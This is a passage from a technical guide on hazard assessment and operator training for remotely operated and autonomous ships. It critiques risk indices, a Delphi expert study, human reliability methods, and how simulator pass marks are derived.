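The consequences also range from an awkward approach to a sinking, which could well be catastrophic, and a single severity score can't cover that range. Separate rows would be clearer, perhaps one for striking the quay and one for capsizing or sinking. If a capsize or sinking happened once in 100 ship-years and caused multiple deaths, its index would be 4 + 4 = 8, as high as the original score.

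It is also unclear whether the frequency score counts errors or harm. On these scales, FI 6 with SI 2 means that this hazard alone causes multiple or severe injuries, or similar harm, every year on every ship, which would be a terrible record for a small ship. The panel may have scored how often the crew make the error rather than how often it hurts somebody. The two are easy to confuse in the English text of the procedure, which mentions "hazard frequency" in one place where the Japanese original refers to how often the harmful effect occurs.

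Itoh recommends conditional estimates for the frequency of individual scenarios. For a takeover, this could mean multiplying three numbers:

frequency of harm = emergency takeovers per year × chance of an error in each × chance that the error causes the harm

With ten emergency takeovers a year, an error in one of every ten, and harm from one error in ten, the frequency of harm is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per year, or FI 5. If the panel leaves out the probability that an error causes harm, the result is FI 6. These numbers are only illustrations, but this omission alone can raise the index by as much as the training later lowers it.

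The row concerns a crew on board, so a panel assessing a ROC would have to adapt it. Causes ashore would include a frozen picture, a delayed link and another ship needing attention at the same time. In Kondo's scenarios, two operators take over together and pass their other ships to colleagues, so an error in either handover needs its own row.

### How much risk reduction to credit to training

A fall from FI 6 to FI 5 means training prevents nine out of ten of these events. Itoh presents no measurements to support this figure. The one-point drop may be just the smallest improvement possible on a scale of whole numbers.

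The formula for the frequency index allows a finer calculation. Starting from one event a year with severity 2, different training effects would give these results:

| Events prevented by training | Events left per ship-year | FI | RI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| 68% | 0.32 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

If the panel rounds to the nearest whole number, training has to prevent a little over two-thirds of the events to lower the risk index from 8 to 7. A course that halved the number of errors would be a considerable success for a college, but it would leave the index at 8.

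Rounding can also exaggerate a small effect. If the starting frequency is 0.35 a year, the exact index is 5.54, which rounds to 6. A course that prevents 20% of the events lowers the frequency to 0.28 and the exact index to 5.45, which rounds to 5. The worksheet would show the same one-point improvement for a 20% reduction as for a 90% reduction. Panels should therefore record the estimated frequency as well as the index.

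The listed causes give another reason for doubt. Training should help crew who are unfamiliar with the switch, and it may help somewhat with time pressure. If the mode-switching failure is a technical fault, training can help the crew notice and work around it but will not prevent it. If each of the three causes accounts for a third of the errors and training eliminates unfamiliarity, the frequency falls by only a third and the risk index is 7.8. Eliminating unfamiliarity alone would reduce the frequency tenfold only if it accounted for at least 90% of the errors.

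"Crew training" also appears among the existing safeguards. The initial frequency of once a year should therefore already include the benefit of some training, and a panel can credit the new method only with the benefit it adds. The panel could justify a large additional benefit if the existing training were a short briefing and the new method included repeated practice under time pressure, but it would need to describe both.

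Direct evidence would come from counting errors in realistic takeovers before and after training. If operators make errors in one takeover out of ten before training, a tenfold reduction means one in 100. Even if no errors occurred, an assessor would need to observe about 300 takeovers to be 95% confident that the error rate was 1% or lower. A ship with ten emergency takeovers a year would need 30 years to supply them, so the evidence will have to come mostly from simulators. An effect measured the day after a course may also fade before the operator next needs the skill.

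*Risk Assessment for Collision Accidents Considering Human Factors* (Uryu and Shinoda, 2024) offers a more explicit way to model the effect. Its method is based on the FSA guidelines and uses a Bayesian network, which links causes and results through conditional probabilities, to estimate how much safety measures contribute through human factors. With such a model, other people can see and challenge the assumed effect of training on each cause, but the probabilities still need evidence.

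The assumed effect also influences how much an owner should spend. FSA compares the cost of a safeguard with the number of equivalent fatalities it averts, and Germany and IACS proposed raising the usual limit from US$3 million to US$8.7 million per fatality averted. With the example's scores, a tenfold reduction averts 0.09 equivalent fatalities per ship-year, which would justify spending up to about $780,000 a year on each ship, while a reduction of one-third would justify about $290,000. Both sums are implausibly high for a course on mode switching, which also suggests that the initial frequency may be too high.

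Until better evidence is available, a cautious panel could choose not to lower the frequency index for training alone, and record the training as a condition of operation. Alternatively, it could credit a range, such as a 20% to 70% reduction, and check whether the decision is the same at both ends. Here the decision would differ, because the exact risk index would be 7.9 with a 20% reduction and about 7.5 with a 70% reduction. The owner would then have good reason to look for a safeguard that doesn't depend on the same person, such as an interlock that stops the ship safely if the mode change fails.

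### Common mistakes

A vague concept of operations makes it hard to estimate the frequency of takeovers, which depends on how often the ship leaves its operational design domain. The example ferry's wind limit is 7 metres per second. Takeovers may happen weekly if the wind at the berth often exceeds that limit, but may be rare if the berth is sheltered. A panel that knows only that "the crew take over when necessary" can't estimate the number of takeovers to within a factor of ten, which alone adds a full point of uncertainty to the index.

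The Japan Ship Technology Research Association and National Maritime Research Institute list owners, builders, designers and system experts as panel members, with navigators, marine engineers and human factors specialists added "as necessary". All three of these added groups are needed when hazards depend on the operator. A designer knows how the mode switch should work, but someone who has berthed ships is more likely to ask what happens when the alarm sounds while the operator is talking to the tug. The panel for a ROC should also include people who have worked in one.

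**Human error rates from other tasks.** Itoh advises setting human error rates according to the characteristics of the task and the design of the display and controls. Suppose a panel uses an error rate of one in 100, taken from routine switching in a quiet control room, when the real rate in a hurried takeover is one in ten. The frequency index will be one point too low, which is enough to move the hazard in the example out of the intolerable band even though no one has added a safeguard.

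**Counting the same safeguard more than once.** Itoh also warns panels against overestimating the effect of barriers, or safeguards. The temptation grows with the number of safeguards listed. A panel might credit a manual, a training course and a clearer alarm with a tenfold reduction each, and take three points off the index. But all three need an operator who is awake and at the controls. If the operator is asleep or away in one emergency out of 20, at least 5% of the original errors remain, so the index can fall by no more than about 1.3 points, however good the safeguards are.

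Germany and IACS proposed that panels document the assumptions and reasoning behind their expert judgements. For a training safeguard, the panel should record which cause the training addresses, what training the operators already had, how many errors it expects the training to prevent, and where that estimate came from. Germany and IACS also noted that a risk rating applies to a particular point in time. The panel therefore has reason to score the takeover again if a software update changes the mode switch or a second ship is added to the operator's screen.

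## Ranking failures when there are few accidents to count

A hazard panel has to estimate how often things go wrong, but there are hardly any accident statistics for remotely operated ships. To compensate, some researchers use the control system's design to work out how it could fail, then ask experts to rank the failures. Others estimate how often an operator will make a mistake, using human reliability methods that mostly come from other industries.

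### How STPA works

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson introduced in 2011, treats an accident as a failure of control. Older methods such as fault trees are used to find the component that broke. STPA also covers accidents caused by bad interactions between components that each work as designed. Park and Kim (2025), in *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, describe the method in four steps. The example below applies them to an operator ashore, a communications link and a ship with nobody on board.

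1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses here are a death and damage to a ship. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss and that people can control through design or operation. Fog therefore doesn't count, but being too close to another vessel does.
2. Draw the control structure. The operator is at the top and the ship at the bottom. Orders for speed, heading and stopping go down over the link, and position, speed, camera pictures and control mode come back up. The operator acts on a "process model", meaning what they believe about the ship at that moment.
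3. Identify the unsafe control actions. Each order can be unsafe in four ways, which the table shows for an order to stop.
4. Develop loss scenarios, which explain why the unsafe action might happen or why a correct order might not work.

| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not order a stop when a vessel crosses close ahead |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The operator orders a stop while another ship follows close behind |
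| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator orders a stop when the other vessel is already closer than the stopping distance |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The operator cancels reverse thrust while the ship is still moving ahead |

The circumstances are part of each entry, because an order to stop is neither safe nor unsafe by itself.

Suppose the link drops out for 20 seconds and the display keeps showing the last picture. A vessel still seems far enough away, so the operator waits and orders the stop too late. A search for broken components might find nothing, because the link may be within its specification, the display may be working as designed, and the operator may be following the procedure. The analyst also has to ask why an order given in time might fail. The link could lose it, the ship's control system could reject it because the automation still has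 control, or the engine could fail to respond.

*Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* combines STPA with a scheme for classifying the human factors behind accidents, which can help an analyst look for causes beyond the operator's mistake.

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and its results depend on the control structure diagram. If the analysts leave a second operator out of the diagram, they will not find the conflicting orders that person might give. Park and Kim acknowledge that unforeseen events may fall outside the analysis.

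### The 92 loss scenarios

Park and Kim applied STPA to ships in a degraded state, with one system outside its operational design domain. They drew the control structure with help from people in the Korean autonomous-ship project and developed the scenarios in expert workshops. Their analysis lists four kinds of loss (major accidents, minor accidents, delays and costs), ten hazards, 31 unsafe control actions and 92 loss scenarios. The unsafe control actions in the separate groups add up to 32, not 31, so either one of the figures is wrong or one action belongs to two groups.

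| Group | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 21 |
| Propulsion | 20 |
| Sensors | 17 |
| Connectivity | 17 |
| Human interaction | 10 |
| Cyber security | 7 |

One unsafe control action is that the ship does not start its backup propulsion when the main propulsion fails. Its loss scenarios include drifting into heavy traffic and drifting towards shallow water. These are results of the failure, but a loss scenario should also give the cause, which many of the 92 summaries omit. An expert judging how likely such a scenario is must imagine a cause, and two experts may well imagine different ones.

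### How the experts scored them

A team that included both researchers then put all 92 scenarios to a panel of 20 experts. *Risk Management Challenges in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASSs)* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists six academics and trainers, five people from shipyards and equipment makers, five masters and chief engineers, and four officials, with an average of 12 years of professional experience. It lists no remote operators among them.

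The team used the Delphi method with two anonymous rounds. In each round, every expert scored every scenario from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability. A high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect. Before the second round, the experts saw the median and spread of the group's scores and could change their own.

### Why a product of three scores misleads

The three scores come from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part or task can fail. The team traditionally multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

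risk priority number = severity × likelihood × detectability

Two very different failures can have the same number:

- severity 5, likelihood 2, detectability 2: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20
- severity 2, likelihood 2, detectability 5: 2 × 2 × 5 = 20

Two failures can have the same product of scores even though few owners would give them the same priority. One could be an unlikely collision that kills many people but that the operator would see coming. The other could be an equally unlikely fault that wastes some fuel and that nobody would notice. Ties are common, because the 125 possible combinations of scores produce only 30 different products.

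Multiplying grades also treats them as quantities, although a severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 2. If each grade represented a tenfold increase, as in the hazard worksheet, severity 5 with likelihood 1 would be the same risk as severity 3 with likelihood 3, but multiplying the grades gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second.

Park and colleagues therefore used an adjusted index, in which severity and likelihood set the basic risk and detectability can raise it by up to 70%:

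risk = severity × likelihood × [1 + 0.7 × (detectability − 1) ÷ 4]

This separates the two failures above, which now score 11.75 and 6.8. But a failure with severity 2, likelihood 5 and detectability 2 also scores 11.75, so a frequent minor failure can still tie with a rare catastrophic one. The researchers describe the formula as heuristic and present no measurements to support the factor of 0.7.

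### The top ten

| Rank | Scenario | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Index | Rank in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Ship fails to avoid hazards after communications fail | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 42.50 | 22 |
| 1= | False distress signal leads to needless evasive action | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 42.50 | 19 |
| 3 | Erratic switching between sensors makes ship move abnormally | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 41.41 | 15 |
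| 4 | Ship drifts into traffic without sending emergency signals | 5.00 | 4.85 | 4.90 | 40.80 | 6 |
| 5 | Ship ignores emergency stop because something blocks the command | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.80 | 40.79 | 26 |
| 6 | Restarting propulsion damages ship further | 4.70 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 39.95 | 21 |
| 7 | Hacker sends false navigation command | 4.95 | 4.70 | 4.95 | 39.35 | 3 |
| 8 | Ship collides because emergency stop comes late | 4.60 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 39.10 | 8 |
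| 9 | Ship loses control in a congested waterway | 4.85 | 4.40 | 5.00 | 36.28 | 10 |
| 10 | Ransomware locks control systems | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.20 | 32.30 | 12 |

The calculation for the last row is 4.55 × 4.55 × [1 + 0.7 × 3.20 ÷ 4] = 32.30. The choice of index makes little difference to the order of these ten, because nearly all the scores are close to 5. Using the plain product of the three scores would only swap third and fourth place.

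Park and colleagues call the ranking stable, but only four of its top ten failures were in the top ten after round one. The two tied for first had been 19th and 22nd.

The scenarios about people, by contrast, fell in the ranking. After round one, a collision caused by the remote operator overriding the automation ranked first, and a longer voyage caused by such an override ranked fourth. None of the ten human interaction scenarios reached the final top ten. This fits poorly with the study's conclusion that the competence of remote operators is central to safety, although an operator could be responsible for a late emergency stop.

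Some of the individual scores are hard to accept. In round one, the panel gave the longer voyage a severity of 4.70 and the collision after a late emergency stop only 4.50. It scored an operator's delayed response to an "abnormal condition" at 26.95, but an operator's slow response to an approaching vessel, one of the most obvious dangers in remote operation, at 7.99, near the bottom of the published list. In two of the 92 scenarios, the ship fails to make an emergency stop because the command is blocked. One ranked fifth and the other is not in the top ten. The lower-ranked one appears to belong to the cyber security group, so the experts may have had a different cause in mind, but the result for the ship is the same.

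The study then sorts the top ten scenarios into groups whose names often don't fit them. It puts the failure to avoid hazards after a loss of communications and the false distress signal under "propulsion and machinery", and the hacker and the ransomware under "sensing and perception". Since its proposed safeguards follow these groups, an assessor should work from the scenarios themselves.

### What Kendall's W measures

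Park and colleagues report that agreement, measured by Kendall's W, rose from 0.07 in the first round to 0.693 in the second. W runs from 0, when the experts' rankings have nothing in common, to 1, when all the rankings are identical. To calculate it, each of m experts ranks n items, and the analyst adds up the ranks that each item received:

W = 12 × Q ÷ [m² × (n³ − n)]

Q is the sum of the squared differences between each item's total and the average total. Suppose three experts rank three scenarios, and the totals are 4, 6 and 8. The average is 6, so Q = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and W = 96 ÷ 216 = 0.44. If all three experts had ranked the scenarios in the same order, the totals would have been 3, 6 and 9, and W would have been 1.

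For consensus, the study required W of at least 0.7 or an interquartile range of at most 1, meaning that the middle half of the answers lie within one point of each other. The second-round W of 0.693 falls just short of 0.7, a difference that hardly matters in practice. The results section describes it as a figure that "approaches" the threshold, but the conclusion wrongly describes it as "well above conventional thresholds".

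A bigger problem is the chi-square statistic, which tests whether agreement could be due to chance. The usual formula is:

chi-square = m × (n − 1) × W

For 20 experts and 92 scenarios, this gives a chi-square of 20 × 91 × 0.693 = 1,261. The study reports 3,265.42 and does not explain the difference. With 20 experts, that figure would require a W of 1.79, but W cannot exceed 1. Counting each expert's three scores as separate rankings would give 60 rankings and a chi-square of 3,784, which doesn't match either. With 60 rankings, the reported chi-square would require a W of only 0.60. Even 1,261 is far more than chance would produce, so the experts probably did agree to some extent, but how closely is uncertain.

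The first-round figure appears to measure whether some types of score, such as severity, tend to be higher than others, such as likelihood, rather than whether the experts agreed about which scenarios were worse. Its chi-square of 256.569 has two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of ranked items, so the test compared three items, not 92. The figures fit a calculation that treats each of the 1,840 combinations of expert and scenario as a separate ranking of its three scores: 1,840 × 2 × 0.07 = 258. Rounding in W accounts for the small difference from the reported value.

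The rise from 0.07 to 0.693 is therefore not evidence that the experts came to agree. They may have agreed fairly well from the start, since the study's round-one rules for its shortlist of 30 required an interquartile range of no more than 1 for all three scores.

### Did feedback produce knowledge or conformity?

Experts can have good reasons to change their scores. A ship's master who knows little about ransomware may sensibly give weight to the rest of the panel's views, and someone who misread an item can correct the mistake. Anonymity also makes it easier for experts to disagree with senior colleagues.

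But the feedback gave the experts only statistics, with no new evidence about ships and no reasons for other people's scores. In the scenario about lost communications, the three scores also rose from 4.40, 3.90 and 4.10 in the first round to 5.00 each at the end. If the experts had simply moved towards the middle of the group, these scores would have stayed near their first-round values.

The study calls these figures medians, but a median of 20 whole numbers must be a whole number or end in .5, so values such as 4.85 are probably averages. If so, a figure of 5.00 would mean that all 20 experts gave the highest possible score. For example, they would all have given needless evasive action after a false distress signal the top score for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Such complete agreement suggests that the panel was endorsing a shortlist rather than estimating each risk.

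Park and colleagues describe the convergence as "informed reconsideration" and the result as "reproducible". They cannot establish either claim without the experts' reasons or a second panel. In a stronger study, the experts would give a written reason for each large change in their scores, and a comparison group would score the scenarios twice without feedback. If both groups changed their scores in the same way, the group statistics would not be the cause.

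### Human reliability methods and CREAM

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will fail at a task. Many methods start with a basic error rate and multiply it by factors for conditions such as time pressure, stress and poor displays. In *Review of human error assessment methods*, de Abreu, Martins and colleagues (2023) examined five established methods for possible use in remote control centres. None was designed for ships, and two came from the nuclear industry.

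The reviewers looked for four problems that remote operators are likely to have: too much information, poor situational awareness, loss of skill through lack of practice, and boredom. Only one method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), had numerical factors for all four, and it covered situational awareness only in part. The reviewers found nothing on situational awareness or boredom in the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM).

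Sezer, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach*, nevertheless chose CREAM for an uncrewed ship controlled from shore. In CREAM, an analyst judges working conditions and uses them to estimate how much control the operator has, from a planned response to a scrambled one. They used a Bayesian network to calculate the probability of each level of control, and combined the experts' judgements by evidential reasoning, a method for merging uncertain opinions.

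The result is a human reliability of 0.888, which means an error probability of 0.112, or about one in nine. How often errors would occur in practice depends on what counts as one operation. If 0.888 applied to each of ten independent tasks, the chance of completing all ten without an error would be 0.888¹⁰, or about 30%. Expert opinion is also not precise enough to justify three decimal places. Akyuz and Senol, in *Enhancing human−machine interaction safety for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) navigation*, combined expert opinions in the same way and used them with SPAR-H, one of the two nuclear methods, to assess a coastal voyage.

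### Failure modes in collision avoidance

In *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used FMEA to analyse a remotely controlled ship that still has a crew. They took nine collision-avoidance tasks from Chinese accident reports on conventional ships. Ten experts (seven academics and three ship's officers) then discussed how each task could go wrong when the operator is ashore, and identified 14 possible errors across the stages of perception, decision-making and execution.

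Zhou and colleagues also criticised the simple product of three scores, and let experts divide their opinion between grades. An expert might judge the frequency of confusing screen information to be 38% "high", 40% "average", 20% "low" and 2% "very low". A Bayesian network turned such judgements into a risk grade for each error. For confusing information, the result was 1% very low, 24% low, 43% average, 28% high and 4% very high. The grades count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Multiplying each percentage by the value of its grade and adding the results gives a score out of 100:

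0 + 6 + 21.5 + 21 + 4 = 52.5

| Error | Score |
|---|---|
| Uncoordinated interaction with the system and failed handover | 70.01 |
| Inexperience in emergencies and errors of judgement | 61.19 |
| Confusing information on the screen | 52.50 |
| Poor seamanship and incorrect operation | 51.83 |
| Failure to identify ships on the route | 50.61 |
| Operating the wrong ship (lowest of the 14) | 21.81 |

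A score of 70 is a position on a scale and does not mean that 70% of handovers fail. The two highest entries each combine two problems, which may have raised their scores. In this study, handover includes passing control from the operator to the crew on board, so the result may not apply to a ship without a crew.

The list of tasks came from accident reports, but every score and weight came from expert judgement. Zhou and colleagues tested the model by changing the inputs slightly and checking that the outputs moved in the right direction. This test can reveal errors in the calculation, but it can't show whether the experts' scores and weights were correct.

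### Predicting errors task by task

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) starts with a detailed list of everything the operator does. The analyst classifies each operation as an action, a check, a selection, or the retrieval or communication of information. They then go through a standard list of errors for that type, such as omitting a check or doing the right thing to the wrong object. For each plausible error, they record the consequences, whether the operator could recover later, how likely and how critical the error is, and a remedy.

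Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, applied SHERPA to an uncrewed vessel carrying out an environmental survey. Three experts who had operated the prototype reviewed the task list, which came from training materials, system documents and observation of software tests. Only 55 of its 421 operations (13%) occur when a survey goes to plan, and most of those are checks. The other 366 are responses to faults, alerts and other abnormal situations, so an assessor who watches only a routine survey will see very little of the job.

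Lynch identified 510 possible errors. The most common type, with 166 entries, was failing to carry out an action, such as taking manual control. The likelihood was low for 94% of the errors, medium for the other 33 and high for none. Of the 77 errors with high criticality, four had medium likelihood and 73 had low likelihood. After leaving out errors low on both scales and grouping similar ones, Lynch listed 46 key errors and proposed changes to the display or alerts for each.

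The task list is fairly well grounded in documents and observation, but the likelihood and criticality ratings are subjective. They came from system documentation written by experts, and Lynch suggests that experienced operators help rate the errors in future. The number of errors identified also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. Splitting one action into three steps could triple the number of omissions listed without changing the risk.

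The SHERPA errors do not include loss of the link, although a failure after lost communications ranked joint first in the Delphi study. SHERPA covers only what the operator does, and Lynch's vessel is designed to hold its position or return to a safe area when it loses contact. A low-risk result for the operator therefore depends on that fallback working, which someone has to test separately.

### Error rates from a simulator

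In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues replaced most of the expert scoring with observation. They had 16 navigators and 16 gamers supervise simulated ferries in a Norwegian canal and take over when two boats were on a collision course. They used the results to build a Bayesian network, in which the probability of a failed takeover is 0.31 when the task is complex (three ferries and 15 other boats).

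The time available, either 20 or 60 seconds, had the greatest effect on takeovers, followed by task complexity and whether the operator received a warning. The researchers still had to choose the conditions and define an adequate takeover, but others can repeat the experiment and count the failures themselves. Five factors at two levels each make 32 combinations, so 32 participants provide little evidence about any one of them. The ferry was only 8.4 metres long and travelled at 3 knots, so a cargo-ship operator's error rate could be quite different.

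## Turning a hazard into a training requirement

A college can't teach directly from a ranked list of failures. One of the two scenarios that tied for first place in the Korean Delphi study was "ship fails to avoid hazards after communications fail". An instructor can't tell from this what the operator should have done, or whether the operator could have done anything at all. To get from the scenario to a course, an assessor has to work through a chain:

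hazard → operator's task → error that matters → competency → KUP item → training method → test → pass mark

Each step depends on the one before it. An assessor who doesn't know which error leads to harm will probably test for something else.

In this example, a cargo ship with nobody on board is in coastal waters in clear weather. Its automation has left its operational design domain, so two operators ashore are steering the ship by remote control. Another ship is crossing two nautical miles away, and the ships are closing at 20 knots. Then part of the data link fails. The camera picture freezes but still looks normal, while a low-bandwidth backup channel carries radar data and steering orders. The ship keeps following its last order. The numbers in this example are illustrative unless a source is named.

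### Is training the right safeguard?

The assessor should first check whether the operator can affect the outcome. Here the operator can, because the backup channel works. If the whole link had failed, even a well-trained operator could only warn others and rely on the ship's fallback state.

Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, looked at this problem on inland vessels. They work at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, and wrote the report for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch waterways agency. None of the measures they recommend against a total loss of the link is training:

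- The supplier of the remote control equipment should check network coverage on every fairway the vessel will use.
- The vessel should have several data channels. They observed an arrangement with three, of which at least two had to be available. If only one is left, remote operation should end.
- A competent person should stay in the wheelhouse, unless the vessel can hold a safe position or track by itself.
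- If the vessel can do that, it should immediately call the boatmaster (the inland equivalent of a master) and a second crew member to the wheelhouse.

They assume that the boatmaster needs at least three minutes to reach the wheelhouse, understand the situation and take control. At 8 knots, a vessel travels about 740 metres in three minutes. A track-keeping autopilot counts as a fallback only if it can detect and avoid other vessels.

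When only part of the link fails, design can still address much of the hazard. If the display marks the picture as old after two seconds, the operator no longer has to spot the freeze. Zhang and colleagues propose displays that adjust their explanations to the operator's state, partly to make takeovers quicker. A colleague could be assigned to watch only the quality of the link. The owner could also narrow the operational design domain by keeping the ship out of busy waters with poor coverage. All these measures can fail, and a warning about an old picture may get lost among other alarms, but they depend less than training does on what one person remembers from a course.

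A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. Take the brief hourly loss of picture that Yoshida and colleagues assumed in *Regulatory Requirements on the Competence of Remote Operator*. Suppose this means one interruption an hour, and the ship is under way for 5,000 hours a year. If one interruption in 1,000 is long enough, and close enough to another ship, to need action, the operators face five dangerous interruptions a year. Suppose also that one operator error in 100 causes a collision, and the hazard panel will accept one such collision in 1,000 ship-years. Then:

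highest acceptable error rate = accepted collisions per year ÷ (dangerous interruptions per year × chance that an error causes a collision)

= 0.001 ÷ (5 × 0.01) = 0.02

Operators may therefore fail in at most one out of 50 dangerous interruptions. To be 95% confident that they meet this limit, an assessor would need 149 simulator runs without an error. If the owner adds an onboard system that prevents nine out of ten of the collisions that operator errors would otherwise cause, the acceptable error rate rises to 0.001 ÷ (5 × 0.001) = 0.2, and 14 runs without an error are enough. A college could realistically arrange that many. Engineers would also have to test the onboard system, but they can repeat such tests thousands of times in simulation.

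Other safeguards often create their own training requirements. If the owner keeps someone in the wheelhouse, that person must stay aware of the traffic and be able to navigate safely until the boatmaster arrives. Schipper and Hijdra note that crew members other than the boatmaster may lack the formal education for this. They recommend research into a new qualification below the boatmaster's.

### The Korean study's measures

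In *Risk Management Challenges in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASSs)*, Park and colleagues derived five groups of measures from their ten highest-ranked scenarios. Most of these are technical and none consists of training, but operators still have something to learn from them. The last column of the table gives examples, which are inferences from the measures and not part of the study.

| Group | Measures proposed | What an operator would still need to know |
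|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | Checks before sailing, automatic fallback, limits for machinery health, rules for escalating a problem to shore | When to call an engineer, and what the ship does by itself |
| Data link | Two communication paths, limits on delay, a limit on how long the ship follows its last command, filters on commands when the link is degraded | What the present delay is, and which orders the ship will refuse |
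| Sensors | Cross-checks between sensors, confidence scores on the display, minimum data quality for remote manoeuvres | What a low score means, and when to stop a manoeuvre |
| Control systems | Monitoring of the chain from command to rudder and engine, reversal of unsafe settings, tests before remote software updates | How to confirm that the ship has carried out an order |
| Displays and alarms | Rules for suppressing and grouping alarms, a limit on the rate of advice, acknowledgement by the operator | Which alarms the system may have hidden |

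The limit on the last command matters most in the example, because the ship is still following an order the operator gave before the picture froze. But an assessor who follows the study's ill-fitting groups would miss this limit, because the measures attached to the loss of communications are mostly engine checks. Park and colleagues attach the data-link measures only to a loss of control in a congested waterway.

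They draw three conclusions for regulators:

- **Competence:** STCW tables should cover remote monitoring, limits on communication delay, troubleshooting that allows for a cyberattack, and planning for recovery. Assessors should test workload management, navigation in degraded conditions, sorting failures by urgency, and supervision of several ships.
- **Watchkeeping:** ROCs should have compulsory limits on duty periods and on each operator's workload, as well as minimum rest periods.
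- **Procedures:** for each degraded state, written procedures should state who is in command, which actions are allowed and when to hand over to local assistance. Regulators should certify the ship and its ROC as one system.

The case for written procedures is fairly strong, because several of the top scenarios involve a ship in a degraded state with no clear next step. The case for workload limits is weaker. Park and colleagues write that the top ten scenarios show risk growing with the number of alarms and ships, but they asked the experts only about severity, likelihood and detectability. Workload limits may well be sensible, but they need other evidence, such as simulator experiments that vary the number of ships.

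Park and colleagues discuss training mainly in an example timetable. Operators would begin drills in degraded operation and remote handover within six months. ROCs would try out competence assessments between six and 18 months, and proposals for STCW would follow. The researchers expect simulator training and certification to be expensive.

### From the error to the pass mark

We can now follow the example through the whole chain, assuming that the owner has installed what technical safeguards it can and that the operator still has to deal with a frozen picture.

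| Step | Entry in this case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Another ship closes while the picture is frozen and the ship follows its last order | Two of the 92 Korean loss scenarios |
| Task | Notice the freeze, find the other ship by radar, choose a manoeuvre, order it and check that it works | The company's procedure (illustrative) |
| Error that matters | The operator trusts the old picture and orders the manoeuvre too late | Analysis of the scenario |
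| Competency | Rebuild situational awareness on a degraded link and act in time | Kondo; Yoshida and colleagues |
| KUP item | Signs of a frozen display; what the backup channel carries; what radar can miss; which functions to put first | British and Japanese drafts, with additions |
| Training method | Unannounced freezes of different lengths on a ROC simulator | Yoshida and colleagues, with additions |
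| Test | A freeze with a crossing ship two nautical miles away and a small boat that radar does not show | Illustrative |
| Pass mark | Correct order within 120 seconds, passing at least half a nautical mile from the ship and clear of the boat | Illustrative |

The task in a training requirement should come from a written procedure. According to Steamship Mutual, a marine insurer, the MASS Code requires a company's safety management system to cover the division of tasks between the ship and the remote operations centre, and actions in fallback states and emergencies. If the procedure doesn't specify whether the operator should turn the ship or order a fallback state, the owner has to decide before anyone can set a test.

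**The error** needs some thought because operators can go wrong in several ways. They might repeat an order because they see no response on the screen, and so turn the ship too far, or they might make a mistake when the picture returns. Two other Korean scenarios concern a ship that does not update its navigation, or ignores critical updates, after reconnection. An assessor can select the errors that could cause harm before anybody corrects them, and build a separate chain for each.

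**The competency and the KUP item** already exist in part. Kondo includes recognising frozen displays in the draft requirements for a Level 1 operator. A Level 2 operator must start evasive manoeuvres early because the situation is difficult to understand from ashore. In the same draft, operators check doubtful data with the crew, which is impossible on an uncrewed ship. The British *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* requires operators at management level to "prioritise vessel functions during conditions of degraded connectivity". Another item covers manoeuvring in the same conditions.

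The KUP item about radar comes from a disagreement between Schipper and Hijdra and the experts they consulted. The experts said that an operator who loses the cameras can simply switch to radar, as in fog. Schipper and Hijdra point out that on the inland waters they studied, only vessels navigating by radar may sail in poor visibility. In clear weather there may also be small boats that are hard to see on radar and have neither a radio nor an identification signal. An operator who learns only to "switch to radar" could avoid the ship and hit a boat, which is why the test includes the boat.

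An operator who expects the picture to freeze will notice it quickly, so the instructor shouldn't announce the freeze in advance. The exercise should also include short, harmless interruptions, or trainees may learn to make a drastic manoeuvre every time the picture freezes.

Existing standards are least useful for setting **the pass mark**. The British criterion for degraded connectivity is that the operator takes "mitigating actions" to prevent hazardous situations. The draft tables that Kondo presents have columns for competence, KUP and methods of demonstration, but none for criteria. The examiner therefore has to supply the standard, as with STCW.

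A time limit can come from the ship itself. At a closing speed of 20 knots, two nautical miles last six minutes. Suppose trials show that the ship must begin its turn while the other vessel is at least one nautical mile away. The ships reach that distance three minutes after the freeze. The assessor keeps one minute in reserve for delays on the link and a second attempt:

time for the operator = (2 − 1) ÷ 20 hours − 60 seconds = 180 − 60 = 120 seconds

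The assessor could also record when the candidate notices the freeze and when they correctly state the other ship's position. If most candidates take 90 seconds to notice, a better display might help, but more ship-handling practice will make little difference.

One successful run is weak evidence of an operator's competence. An operator who fails one run in five still has a 33% chance of passing five different runs in a row (0.8⁵). The time limit defines good performance, but the assessor also needs enough runs to tell whether a candidate meets it reliably.

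### Goal-based gap analysis

The competency in this chain came from a particular failure. Yoshida and colleagues developed a more general way to find missing competencies. Their goal-based gap analysis compares what an officer knows on the bridge with what an operator can know ashore.

1. Set a goal. Theirs is that the operator should have situational awareness as good as that of an officer on board.
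2. List the information the officer uses. For each item, record which instruments supply it and which of the officer's own senses do.
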